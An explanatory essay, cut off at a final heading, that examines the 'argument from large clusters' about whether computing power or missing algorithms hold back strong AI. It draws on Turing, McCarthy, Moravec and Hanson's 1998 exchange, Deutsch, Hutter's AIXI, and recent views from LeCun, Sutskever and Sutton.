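# Is computing power the bottleneck for strong AI? The argument from large clusters

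## What the argument says

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. People have argued about what stands in its way since the first electronic computers. Two common answers are that machines are too slow and that nobody has found the right algorithm, the step-by-step procedure a program carries out. The argument from large clusters supports the second answer. A slow machine can still run any program, only slowly. If strong AI lacked nothing but speed, somebody with a very large computer could run a slow version of it now. Nobody does, so something else must be missing.

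Many writers call such a system AGI, for artificial general intelligence, but some of their definitions are more demanding than others. Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) lists several. One is that a system could replace an above-average worker in many industries, counting only remote jobs to exclude robotics. A more extreme one includes consciousness, malice and superintelligence. The argument from large clusters requires only the ability to do cognitive work, at any speed, so a system that takes two years to write a good legal brief still counts as able to write one. This meaning is unrelated to the philosopher John Searle's use of "strong AI", which concerns whether a machine has a mind.

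A cluster is a group of processors that work together on one job. Here the word includes supercomputers and AI data centres. Engineers measure a cluster's speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers it does each second. FLOP without the "/s" is a count of operations. A cluster running at 10^15 (a thousand trillion) FLOP/s does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

Both the rate and the total amount of computing matter, because AI developers use computing in three ways. Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training is the long calculation that adjusts those numbers until the network's outputs fit its examples. Inference is running the finished network. Researchers also run experiments to test ideas before they commit to a main training run. Experiments and training require a total amount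 of computing that must be completed before there is a finished network to run. Running a mind at human pace then requires a certain amount of computing per second. The argument from large clusters is, on its face, about inference, and much of the trouble with it comes from that focus.

### Why a slow machine can run any program

The idea that speed is separate from ability goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered machines that jump from one distinct state to another. His simplest example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one position. A small table describes the whole device by giving the next position for each combination of present position and lever setting. A person or a computer can use the table to work out what the wheel will do,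 and the answer is the same whether the computer takes a microsecond or a week to work out each click.

A digital computer is a device of this kind, with vastly more states. So one computer can imitate another by storing a description of the other's state, looking up what the other would do next, and recording the new state. If imitating each step takes fifty steps, the calculation takes fifty times as long but gives the same result. In principle, a single processor can also replace many running in parallel, by doing each one's share in turn and storing the intermediate results. Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", one digital computer can do the work of any other, given a suitable program for each case. He counted the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never completed, as equivalent to the Manchester computer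 of Turing's day, though the Engine would have been about 100 times slower.

Turing added the condition that the machine must have enough storage for everything it has to keep track of. He defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can take, which for the Manchester computer came to about 165,000. A machine of that size cannot carry out a process that needs to distinguish more than 2^165,000 states, however long it runs.

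Suppose, then, that a mind needs 10^15 operations a second to think at human pace. The figure is for illustration only, since published estimates for the brain lie many powers of ten apart. Suppose also that the largest machine to hand has plenty of memory but does only 10^12 operations a second. The slowdown factor, the speed the program needs divided by the speed the machine has, is

10^15 ÷ 10^12 = 1,000.

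An hour of human thought would take the machine 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. If it started a three-hour mathematics exam on New Year's Day, it would finish in early May. No business would pay for such a slow worker, but a good exam result would still be historic. It would show that a machine can do that kind of thinking, and the remaining task would be to build faster hardware.

### The premises and the conclusion

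Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Lack of speed only slows a program down.
2. If anyone knew the algorithm for strong AI, somebody with a cluster would run it, however slowly.
3. Nobody sees such a system running.
4. So something other than speed is missing.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. It has the form logicians call modus tollens, "if A then B; not B; therefore not A". Here A is "we have everything strong AI requires except speed", and B is "a slow strong AI exists in public view". Without the claim about slowness, a defender of the hardware explanation could answer that the algorithm exists but the machines are too slow to run it.

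The argument assumes, without stating it, that a slow strong AI would not stay secret. It also leaves unstated that its conclusion is weaker than the one people usually draw. "Something other than speed" could be an algorithm, but it could equally be memory, data, money or a finished training run. The argument by itself does not rule out these alternatives, so it does not show that an algorithm is missing.

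Hardly anyone would be certain that somebody would have run a known algorithm, so suppose the premise is only probable. Let q be the chance that a known algorithm would by now have led to a visible slow system. If the algorithm is unknown, we would expect no such system, so seeing none multiplies the odds that the algorithm is known by 1 − q. Starting from even odds, the probability that it is known falls to about 9 per cent if q is 0.9, but only to 33 per cent if q is 0.5. The argument's strength therefore depends almost entirely on how confident one can be that a known algorithm would already have produced a visible machine.

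Some people are very confident. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes as influential the opinion that AGI algorithms, once somebody has them, could run almost at once on chips and data centres that already exist. (The post doubts a policy argument that people build on this opinion.)

### Where the premises can fail

Memory is the simplest gap, and Turing's own condition already covers it. A computer that is too slow only delays a program, but one with too little memory cannot run it at all. Engineers can keep part of the program on disk, which makes it run more slowly, but only until the disks are full. When Turing forecast that computers would play his imitation game passably in about fifty years, he gave a figure for their storage, about 10^9, but none for their speed.

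Training is a more serious problem for the argument. In the example of the 42-day hour, the program was ready to start. A neural network's finished program comes out of training, so a person could know exactly how to train a strong AI and still not have one. Lack of speed "only slows" training too. But if training needed a few centuries on the available machine, we would see no strong AI, just as if nobody knew how to start the training, and the reason would be lack of speed.

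The argument also assumes that someone can afford a slow demonstration and believes it would work. *Quick sanity check*, a forum post from the period when people measured such costs against the language model GPT-3, asks whether humanity could already build human-level AGI and lacks only the funding. Its estimate, which it calls extremely rough, is $100 billion for ten subjective years of training, or perhaps $40 billion if four years would be enough. Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long* reports the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that the obstacle is now having enough money to buy all the computing power in the world. The fact that nobody has a slow strong AI strongly supports the argument if one would cost a billion dollars, but doesn't support it at all if one would cost as much as every chip on Earth.

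Turing's result covers running the same program more slowly, but not running a smaller program for longer. Builders whose cluster is too weak will be tempted to shrink the network until it runs at a tolerable speed, and the smaller network may lack abilities that no amount of waiting can restore. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) considers how the performance of a general AI would change if roughly the same algorithms ran on more hardware, and concludes that nobody knows. For the same reason, an observer who sees a weak system on a large cluster cannot tell whether it has the wrong algorithm or the right one at too small a size. Some tasks also have time limits, so a system that runs a thousand times too slowly cannot drive a car or bargain with an impatient seller, however skilled it is.

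Last, the observation that nobody sees such a system was beyond dispute in 1950, but in 2026 AI systems do a great deal of professional work faster than people do. Whether the observation still holds depends on how strictly one reads "nearly all cognitive tasks".

### An exchange on LessWrong, 2015

People seldom set out the argument in numbered steps. More often someone makes it in a sentence or two during a discussion, as happened in November 2015 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. crmflynn's *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* (2015) proposed that people might take comfort from building simulated worlds with an afterlife in them, but in the comments three users, Lumifer, jacob_cannell and V_V, argued about when AGI would come.

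jacob_cannell expected it around the end of Moore's law, the long-running trend by which chips hold ever more components, because hardware would then reach the level of the brain. Lumifer replied that hardware was not the constraint: AGI was a software problem, and bigger supercomputers would not solve it. Of course they could, jacob_cannell answered, "it just wouldn't be economical". He counted cost as part of the definition, so that a mind on a billion-dollar machine would not be practical AGI. And the mathematics, he added, was already worked out.

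Lumifer gives a short version of the argument from large clusters. If people could build an AGI on a billion dollars' worth of hardware, they would certainly do it, "if only as a proof of concept". A billion is not much money to certain organisations.

jacob_cannell did not dispute the motive. He asked what the owner of the billion-dollar machine would have on the first day. Even with the design complete and the machine running at human speed, the result would be an infant, and its education to adulthood would take decades. Nor would the design be right at the first attempt; he put the chance of that at essentially zero. To get anywhere, researchers would need to run a mind in real time on far less than a supercomputer, so that they could afford to fail. This is a strong reply. If each attempt takes decades and most attempts fail, the absence of a working system in 2015 is what one would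 expect even if the general principles were known.

But Lumifer asked why the first design should fail if the mathematics was all worked out. jacob_cannell answered that the line between software and hardware had blurred, since machines now learned most of their software automatically. The two meant different things by "worked out". jacob_cannell meant the general theory of learning from evidence, which he identified with Bayesian inference, the rule for revising probabilities as data come in. Lumifer meant a design that works. In Lumifer's sense, jacob_cannell had granted the conclusion, because a working design was missing. But he had not granted that the design could be found without much more computing, and the bare argument gives no reason to think it could.

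V_V raised a different objection to jacob_cannell's view. He doubted that anyone, even in machine learning, took seriously the idea of just making neural networks bigger. He thought a network the size of the brain would memorise its training examples and fail on anything new, whereas a child can learn what an apple is without seeing a thousand labelled examples. jacob_cannell replied that a child has years of visual experience before it names an apple, and that the recent surge in AI came almost entirely from running 1980s techniques at larger scale on modern graphics chips.

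V_V doubted that a general theory amounted to a solution. He wrote that one could just as well have declared everything settled once the first digital computers were running, and he recalled the Dartmouth conference of 1956, whose organisers expected ten clever people to make significant advances on several basic problems of AI in two months. jacob_cannell drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, arguing that even with all the right mathematics, the Dartmouth group would still have had to wait about sixty years for hardware and software efficient enough to use it.

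No one in the thread could settle this by reasoning, but V_V had made a prediction that could be tested with a big enough cluster. Over the following decade, several companies built such clusters and trained much larger networks on them.

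## The view that the algorithms are missing

Lumifer told the LessWrong thread in 2015 that AGI was a software problem, an idea that was by then nearly forty years old. In 1976 Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, argued in an essay that AI needed about a million times more processing power. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, but he thought that "present computers well enough programmed" could achieve it.

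A person can accept either of these claims without the other. The ideas of 1976 may have been inadequate and the machines too slow. McCarthy allowed for something like this when he wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power.

McCarthy's best evidence concerned vision. Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, meaning methods that work by trying everything. McCarthy called this "simply false." By Moravec's own estimates, fully processing a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points should take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer processor, the KL-10, would need under nine hours. So anyone with a brute-force method for vision should have been able to demonstrate it.

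This applies the argument from large clusters to a single picture. It works better there than for a whole mind because the machine existed, the run would have taken a day or two, and nobody had to raise a billion dollars. But it still depends on Moravec's estimate. If seeing takes a thousand times more computing than he thought, the lack of a demonstration in 1976 is little evidence of whether the method was right.

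McCarthy (2007) still held this view in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, where he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought programs had plenty of speed and memory but could do only what their designers understood well enough to write down. In his view, whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers have failed to understand how to do the task efficiently.

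He used chess as an example. A human player divides a position into parts, analyses each, and then considers how they interact. Chess programs evaluated the position as a whole and made up for not dividing it with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. In Go, where dividing the board matters more, programs still played very badly despite considerable effort to improve them.

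Later progress in Go only partly supported McCarthy's view. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Faster search of the kind Deep Blue used had not been enough, so McCarthy was right that Go needed a new method. But nobody at DeepMind wrote down how people divide a Go board. Neural networks learned to judge positions from a huge number of games, using far more computing than any laboratory had in 1977. McCarthy could still say that using so much computing shows a lack of understanding, but by that reasoning no success achieved with heavy computing could count against his view.

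### Minsky and Russell

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, held a similar opinion. He wrote in *Chapter 8 "Smart Machines"* (1996) that computers had become powerful enough to simulate minds, as long as people could describe them "clearly enough for our programmers" to write the code. The book *Beyond AI* (2007) says that Minsky "keeps insisting" that existing processing power was adequate. Its author quoted the 1996 passage about two years later in a post for the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank. The author's own figure for Minsky's requirement, chosen for convenience, was 10^11 operations a second, about the speed of an expensive PC at the time.

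Minsky based his opinion on practical experience. In the early 1950s he built a learning machine out of about 400 vacuum tubes, which simulated a rat finding its way through a maze. It took longer to learn harder problems and never seemed to learn some, and larger networks sometimes performed worse. In the 1960s he and Seymour Papert tried to build a robot that could see. One researcher looked for the edges of objects, but some edges were hidden and others were only decoration. Another looked for surfaces, which also worked only some of the time. Minsky concluded that no single method was enough and that AI lacked a way to combine many. He saw the brain as a collection of hundreds of makeshift devices that compensate for one another's failures.

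The maze machine was very small, though, and could hardly show how networks with billions of connections would behave. V_V and jacob_cannell were still arguing with the same gap in the evidence in 2015.

The best-known modern statement of the view comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that software was holding AI back. He wrote that running a badly designed algorithm on a faster computer "just means you get the wrong answer more quickly", and that nobody knew how to make a machine really intelligent "even if it were the size of the universe". He calculated that Summit, the fastest supercomputer of early 2019, already slightly exceeded the raw capacity of a human brain, yet it was not intelligent.

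Russell's remark is true of an algorithm that gives the same answer however much it computes. A pocket calculator with a fault in its square-root program will give the same wrong answer on a faster chip, only sooner. But a chess program usually finds a better move when it has time to look further ahead, and a neural network often improves with more training, so more computing can turn their wrong answers into right ones. Russell's remark therefore doesn't settle whether any known algorithm keeps improving all the way to strong AI.

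Russell thought hardware could help in two ways. Faster machines shorten experiments, which speeds up research. A large quantum computer, if one is ever built, might also let researchers bypass some barriers by brute force "rather than waiting for real conceptual advances in AI". The second is hard to reconcile with his remark about the universe. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell wrote that the breakthroughs leading to general-purpose AI are much harder to predict than the field's ordinary progress, a view McCarthy shared. If the missing part is an idea, trends in chip speed can't be used to predict when someone will have it.

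### Deutsch's missing theory of knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks the missing piece is philosophical. In an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He was still sure that AGI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to imitate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as one likes. In his view, ordinary computers are therefore the right kind of machine, but people don't understand how a mind creates new explanations.

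Deutsch takes his account of that process from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess and then criticise their guesses. Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) gives the example of an early human who watches somebody cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To copy this usefully, the watcher has to guess what the groove is for. Deutsch thinks Bayesian inference, which jacob_cannell had taken to be the mathematics of intelligence, is not enough, because it can choose among guesses or adjust them but cannot produce a new one.

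Programmers improved chess programs by increasingly limiting their search to moves likely to win. A thinker, Deutsch argues, also searches, through a space of ideas far too large to check one by one, but has no fixed goal and revises its aims as it goes. He concludes that anyone who wants to build an AGI must stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Developers train almost every important AI system that way today.

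Deutsch even objects to the word "algorithm" because mathematicians define it very narrowly, though he says in Joseph Noel Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* that this probably makes little difference. It makes little difference here, since a cluster could run the kind of program he has in mind as well as any other.

Deutsch thinks the missing piece may be small. He argues that humans can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, so the recipe for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. He concludes that it is plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough". But a small genetic change can also produce much more of the same tissue, and a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. A defender of the hardware explanation could therefore use the same DNA evidence to argue that the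 difference is mostly scale. Minsky would also have rejected the single idea, because he thought the mind relied on hundreds of makeshift devices.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, replied to Deutsch in the 2012 essay *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He blamed the delay on weak hardware, small budgets, and the difficulty of making many components work together in one system, rather than on a philosophical error. He agreed that nobody had a working design, but thought that people had enough ideas to build one and lacked the means to combine and test them.

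Deutsch's claim of no progress has become harder to defend since 2012. Developers train language models with the technique he wants them to abandon, and these models now do work that many readers of his essay would have taken for AGI. He can answer that the models are a different kind of program and that no amount of useful work makes them thinkers. That answer depends on his definition of AGI, which requires more than the ability to do cognitive work.

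### A recipe for a machine without limits

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter showed in 2000 how an unlimited computer could act intelligently in almost any setting, using a design he called AIXI. So Russell's remark about a machine the size of the universe is false in theory if it is taken literally to mean that no amount of hardware would help.

AIXI acts in turns. On each turn it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is just a number. It assumes that some computer program produces what it observes, but does not know which. So it considers every possible program, discards those that conflict with what it has seen so far, and gives each remaining program q a weight of

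2^(−ℓ(q)),

where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about 1/1,000,000, so simple explanations count for much more than complicated ones. AIXI then compares every policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions in response to what happens. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π),

where R(q, π) is the total reward the policy would earn, up to some chosen date, if q were the true program. The sum runs over all the programs that fit the evidence, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest value.

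AIXI avoids the problem Deutsch sees in Bayesian inference. It never has to invent a new guess, because every guess a computer can express is on its list from the start. Deutsch would still object that AIXI pursues a reward somebody else chose. By his definition it isn't a person, but strong AI doesn't have to be one.

No real computer can run AIXI, even slowly. It would have to know what every program eventually does, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Hutter therefore described a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each at most t steps per turn. Each program has to propose an action and state how much reward it expects. AIXItl keeps the programs that it can prove never overstate this figure, and takes the action with the highest one. Apart from a long search for proofs at the start, a turn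 costs about

t × 2^l

steps. Every extra bit of length doubles the cost.

Each added bit doubles the number of possible programs, so trying them all soon becomes impractical on any machine. At 10^18 instructions a second, Russell's figure for Summit, trying every 100-bit program would take about 40,000 years, even at a single step per program. With a billion times the processing power, the amount McCarthy imagined, the same search could cover programs only 30 bits longer, because 2^30 is about a billion. Thirty bits is less than four typed characters. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the whole universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since it began, enough to run one step of every program of about 400 bits, or fifty characters.

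Russell may therefore be right about a machine the size of our universe, if it can only search exhaustively and the shortest program for strong AI is longer than fifty characters. Nobody knows how long that program is. But he cannot be right about machines in general. Unlimited computing would solve the problem, at least in theory, so the missing algorithm must be an efficient one.

Many researchers reply that a recipe like this is no use to anyone. For comparison, one way to sort a pack of 52 cards is to try every possible order until one is right, but there are about 8 × 10^67 orders. A decent sorting method needs fewer than 300 comparisons. Someone who knew only the first method would need a better algorithm, not just a faster computer. Russell, in *Defining Intelligence*, makes a related point about agents, which can do only so much computing "before the world changes". An agent that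 finds the perfect move too late has not acted intelligently.

AIXI's guarantees are also weaker than they sound. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. Still, in 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation of AIXI by replacing the list of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors and sampling possible futures instead of checking them all. It learned simple games from experience, including a small version of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which only part of the maze was visible. But these changes gave up most of AIXI's generality, and an algorithm for strong AI would need to keep far more of it while still running on a feasible amount of computing power.

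### What researchers now say is missing

The leading researchers who argued in 2025 and 2026 that something is missing want a better way for machines to learn, and they expect to need large clusters to run it. Unlike McCarthy, none of them proposes to write down the mechanisms of thought by hand or thinks the computers of 1977 would be enough.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company around his own approach. He says that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how the world works that lets a system predict the results of its actions and plan. He often compares them with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is weaker than it looks,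 because much of what a child sees is repetitive and blind children grow up intelligent without visual data.

LeCun's alternative is to train a network on video to predict a summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, so that it can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then use robot arms to pick up and put down objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is some evidence that the idea works, though moving objects is far from strong AI. If a language model without this kind of world model learned an unfamiliar physical job in about twenty hours of practice, as quickly as a teenager learns to drive, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view.

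Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the gap is in generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. A model can do very well on tests, yet when asked to fix a programming error it may introduce a second, and when asked to fix the second it may bring back the first. Sutskever compares such a model to a student who has practised competition problems for 10,000 hours, while a more gifted student might practise for 100 and go on to a better career.

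In the same interview he described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, now with big computers. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He also pointed out that no experiment behind the transformer, the network design that most language models use, needed more than 64 of the chips of 2017. A much larger model built with present methods would be evidence against his view if it learned new skills from as few examples as a person does and was as reliable at work as in tests.

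Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, told Patel in September 2025 that language models are a dead end. He is a surprising member of this group because his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a standard text for people who believe in computing power. He argued that language models learn to imitate what people say and have no goal in the world, so they can't learn from succeeding or failing at one. Animals learn from what happens to them throughout their lives, and Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding a person.

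Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. When Patel brought up the models' success in mathematics, Sutton said that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the world behaves. His view would be hard to defend if a language model trained first on human text then learned from its own experience in the world better than systems that started without the text.

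It is harder to say what would change Deutsch's mind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a test to him in which a future model called GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and explains how. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch does not think anyone can test for AGI the way they test software. He says we know that people are general intelligences from their stories, and above all from how they choose their motivations. A correct theory of quantum gravity would not be enough for him unless the machine had also chosen the problem for its own reasons.

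## The view that computing power sets the pace

Moravec got his million-fold figure in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the essay that drew McCarthy's reply, by comparing the human visual system with a PDP-10, the kind of machine Stanford's AI researchers shared. He thought this shortage of computing power misdirected the whole field, because researchers spent their time looking for methods efficient enough to run on their machines without knowing whether such methods existed. With more power, they could run several clumsy methods, see which worked best, and improve it.

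Moravec compared AI to flight. He argued that an inventor with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing, but "with enough power anything will fly", and an aeroplane that already flies is easier to improve. The example is awkward for him, though. Samuel Langley, whom Moravec names as an inventor short of power, launched a full-sized aeroplane twice in 1903 with an engine of about 50 horsepower, and it fell into the Potomac both times. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower. They had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and worked out how to steer.

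Moravec reckoned that a million small computers at $1,000 each would match a person, and that the price of this much computing power would fall from $1 billion to $1 million in about ten years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled imagining a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, in which the growing computer would be a platform for evolving the algorithms. He did not claim to have a program for strong AI; researchers would build the hardware first and use it to find one.

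### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, supported the argument with a history of the computing power used in AI. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), which he compared to the brain of an insect. AI researchers had used cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A computer cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s (Moravec 1998, *Power and Presence*). By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer could do 1 MIPS, and researchers had no need for cheaper machines. The power available to each program then began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

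Computers' abilities grew at the same time. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across the country in the 1990s. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, so at 1 MIPS the proof would have taken nearly five years.

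Moravec used chess as something like a control group. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, so chess programs were never limited to 1 MIPS. They improved throughout those decades, from a beginner's level in 1956 to beating the world champion in 1997. Moravec credited a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. This is good evidence that weak computers held back some parts of AI. It is weaker evidence about the whole field, because a chess program can use extra speed to look further ahead, but nobody had a program that could use extra speed to understand a story.

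Researchers still disagree about this period. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sides with Moravec, arguing that slow processors and small memories forced early researchers to simplify the world drastically and to make up for the missing detail with explicit logical reasoning. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) attributes the field's slumps partly to weak hardware, but also to mathematical limits on what the leading methods could represent, how easily they could be trained and how few examples they could learn from. It argues that progress lasted only after new algorithms and network designs had eased those limits. Both accounts can be right, because weak hardware and mathematical limits could each have been enough to make a method fail.

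### How close the machines of 1998 were

Moravec estimated that a human mind needs about 100 million MIPS, a figure he scaled up from an estimate for the retina. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, so he put them within a factor of a hundred of a human mind. One can make the argument from large clusters with these figures. A program that runs 100 times slower than a human mind takes about four days to do an hour of thinking and less than two weeks to finish a three-hour exam. If the algorithm had been known, the owner of a supercomputer could have demonstrated strong AI before the end of the twentieth century.

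Researchers who had working programs did run them this slowly. Moravec mentions vision programs that could find objects in a cluttered bin, a job he thought needed 10,000 MIPS. Their programmers demonstrated them on 10 MIPS machines by waiting about an hour for the answer. The slowdown was a factor of 1,000, ten times the factor for a whole mind.

He gave an economic explanation for why nobody had built a slow mind. A supercomputer cost about $20 million and could solve physics problems that nothing else could, so nobody would use one to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He also expected developers to train robots on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots. If that ratio held for a human-level robot, the machines of 1998 were tens of thousands of times too slow for the training. This would have been a better explanation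 than the economic one, but he didn't use it.

### The exchange with Robin Hanson, 1998

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, published in the same journal as the essay, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace. If it was the typical researcher's, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers would make AI advance much faster. If it was the largest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that this machine had also stayed at 1 MIPS. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, early computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

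Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money, and that all the millions spent on it over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer. Almost all supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons at national laboratories or to break codes at the National Security Agency. In 1992 he had tried running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The program had to keep lining up two grids of data, which was slow because the processors took so long to exchange messages. He tried half a dozen approaches but never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful speed, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk.

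His experience exposes a weakness in the argument from large clusters. Many slow processors can't always do the work of one fast one, because they may spend most of their time waiting for one another. Adding up the processors' speeds can therefore greatly overstate how fast a cluster would run a particular program.

Another commenter, David Villa, asked why nobody would spend $20 million just to prove that human-level AI was possible, a question similar to one Lumifer asked in 2015. Moravec answered that it would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people saw a need for it or believed it would pay off. His answer was reasonable in 1998 but soon became weaker. In 2004 Moravec described a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that had cost about $6 million. It did more than 10 trillion operations a second, about a tenth of what he thought was needed to match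 a human mind.

Discussing the idea of firing researchers, Moravec calculated that moving the equipment of 99 per cent of AI sites to the remaining 1 per cent would give each of those sites 100 times the computing power, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress. But he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson replied that, by this logic, progress should still speed up, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the sites would leave each with ten times as much. He asked whether Moravec supported the plan.

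Hanson also questioned the choice of evidence. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought computing power limited progress in those fields, and had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect progress on their problems to follow improvements in hardware. Moravec thought that a mind needed trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster computers would help anyone acquire that knowledge, Moravec said only that larger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering, which he hoped a robot industry would pay for. Large computers later made it possible for language models to acquire much of their knowledge from text that people had already written on the internet.

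When Hanson pressed him, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, "say 100 Teraops dumped on a few researchers overnight". He still thought computing power set the pace under the circumstances of the time.

A few days later he offered a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a standard workstation with its support. The workstation does 100 MIPS in year 1, strong AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. Since 2^20 is about a million, a standard workstation becomes powerful enough in about year 20. If each researcher has k times the standard computing budget, the machine is ready in about year

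20 − log₂(k).

Moravec then considered firing some of the researchers and spending the money on larger computers for the rest. The last column of the table gives the number of researchers multiplied by the number of years they have.

| Researchers | Computing for each (standard = 1) | Year the machine is ready | Researcher-years available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 |
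| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 |

Ten researchers could succeed six years earlier, but only if they made every necessary discovery with less than a hundredth of the labour. Moravec did not think they could. He wrote that many advances depend on luck, and that getting lucky requires enough attempts.

So computing power determines when strong AI arrives in this model only if the discoveries are made in time, which Moravec assumes in the first scenario. The argument from large clusters is also an objection to this model. A machine costing $10 million a year can run strong AI from year 14. If the thousand researchers haven't demonstrated strong AI on such a machine before year 20, either nobody will pay for it or the discoveries are incomplete.

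Hanson called this the start of a model. It still needed a production function, a formula for the rate of successful experiments given the number of researchers and the amount of computing. Economists have since tried to measure one. He pointed out that if adding workers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough.

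Moravec's concession to Hanson weakens his view considerably. A hundred teraops is 100 million MIPS, the amount of computing power he thought a human mind needs. He had therefore agreed that a few researchers who suddenly received a computer as powerful as a brain would still lack something else, which is also the conclusion of the argument from large clusters. After this concession, his rule that AI improves at the pace of hardware applies only to researchers who are short of computing power.

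The weaker claim still explains why AI made little progress in the thirty years its computers ran at 1 MIPS. When another commenter, Włodzisław Duch, objected that speed was only one necessary condition, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, but he estimated that AI's computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. With a gap that large, even a correct design would have achieved little. Moravec also has a defence in the word "overnight", because researchers who had such a machine for ten years might find the missing parts by trial and error.

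### *The Bitter Lesson*

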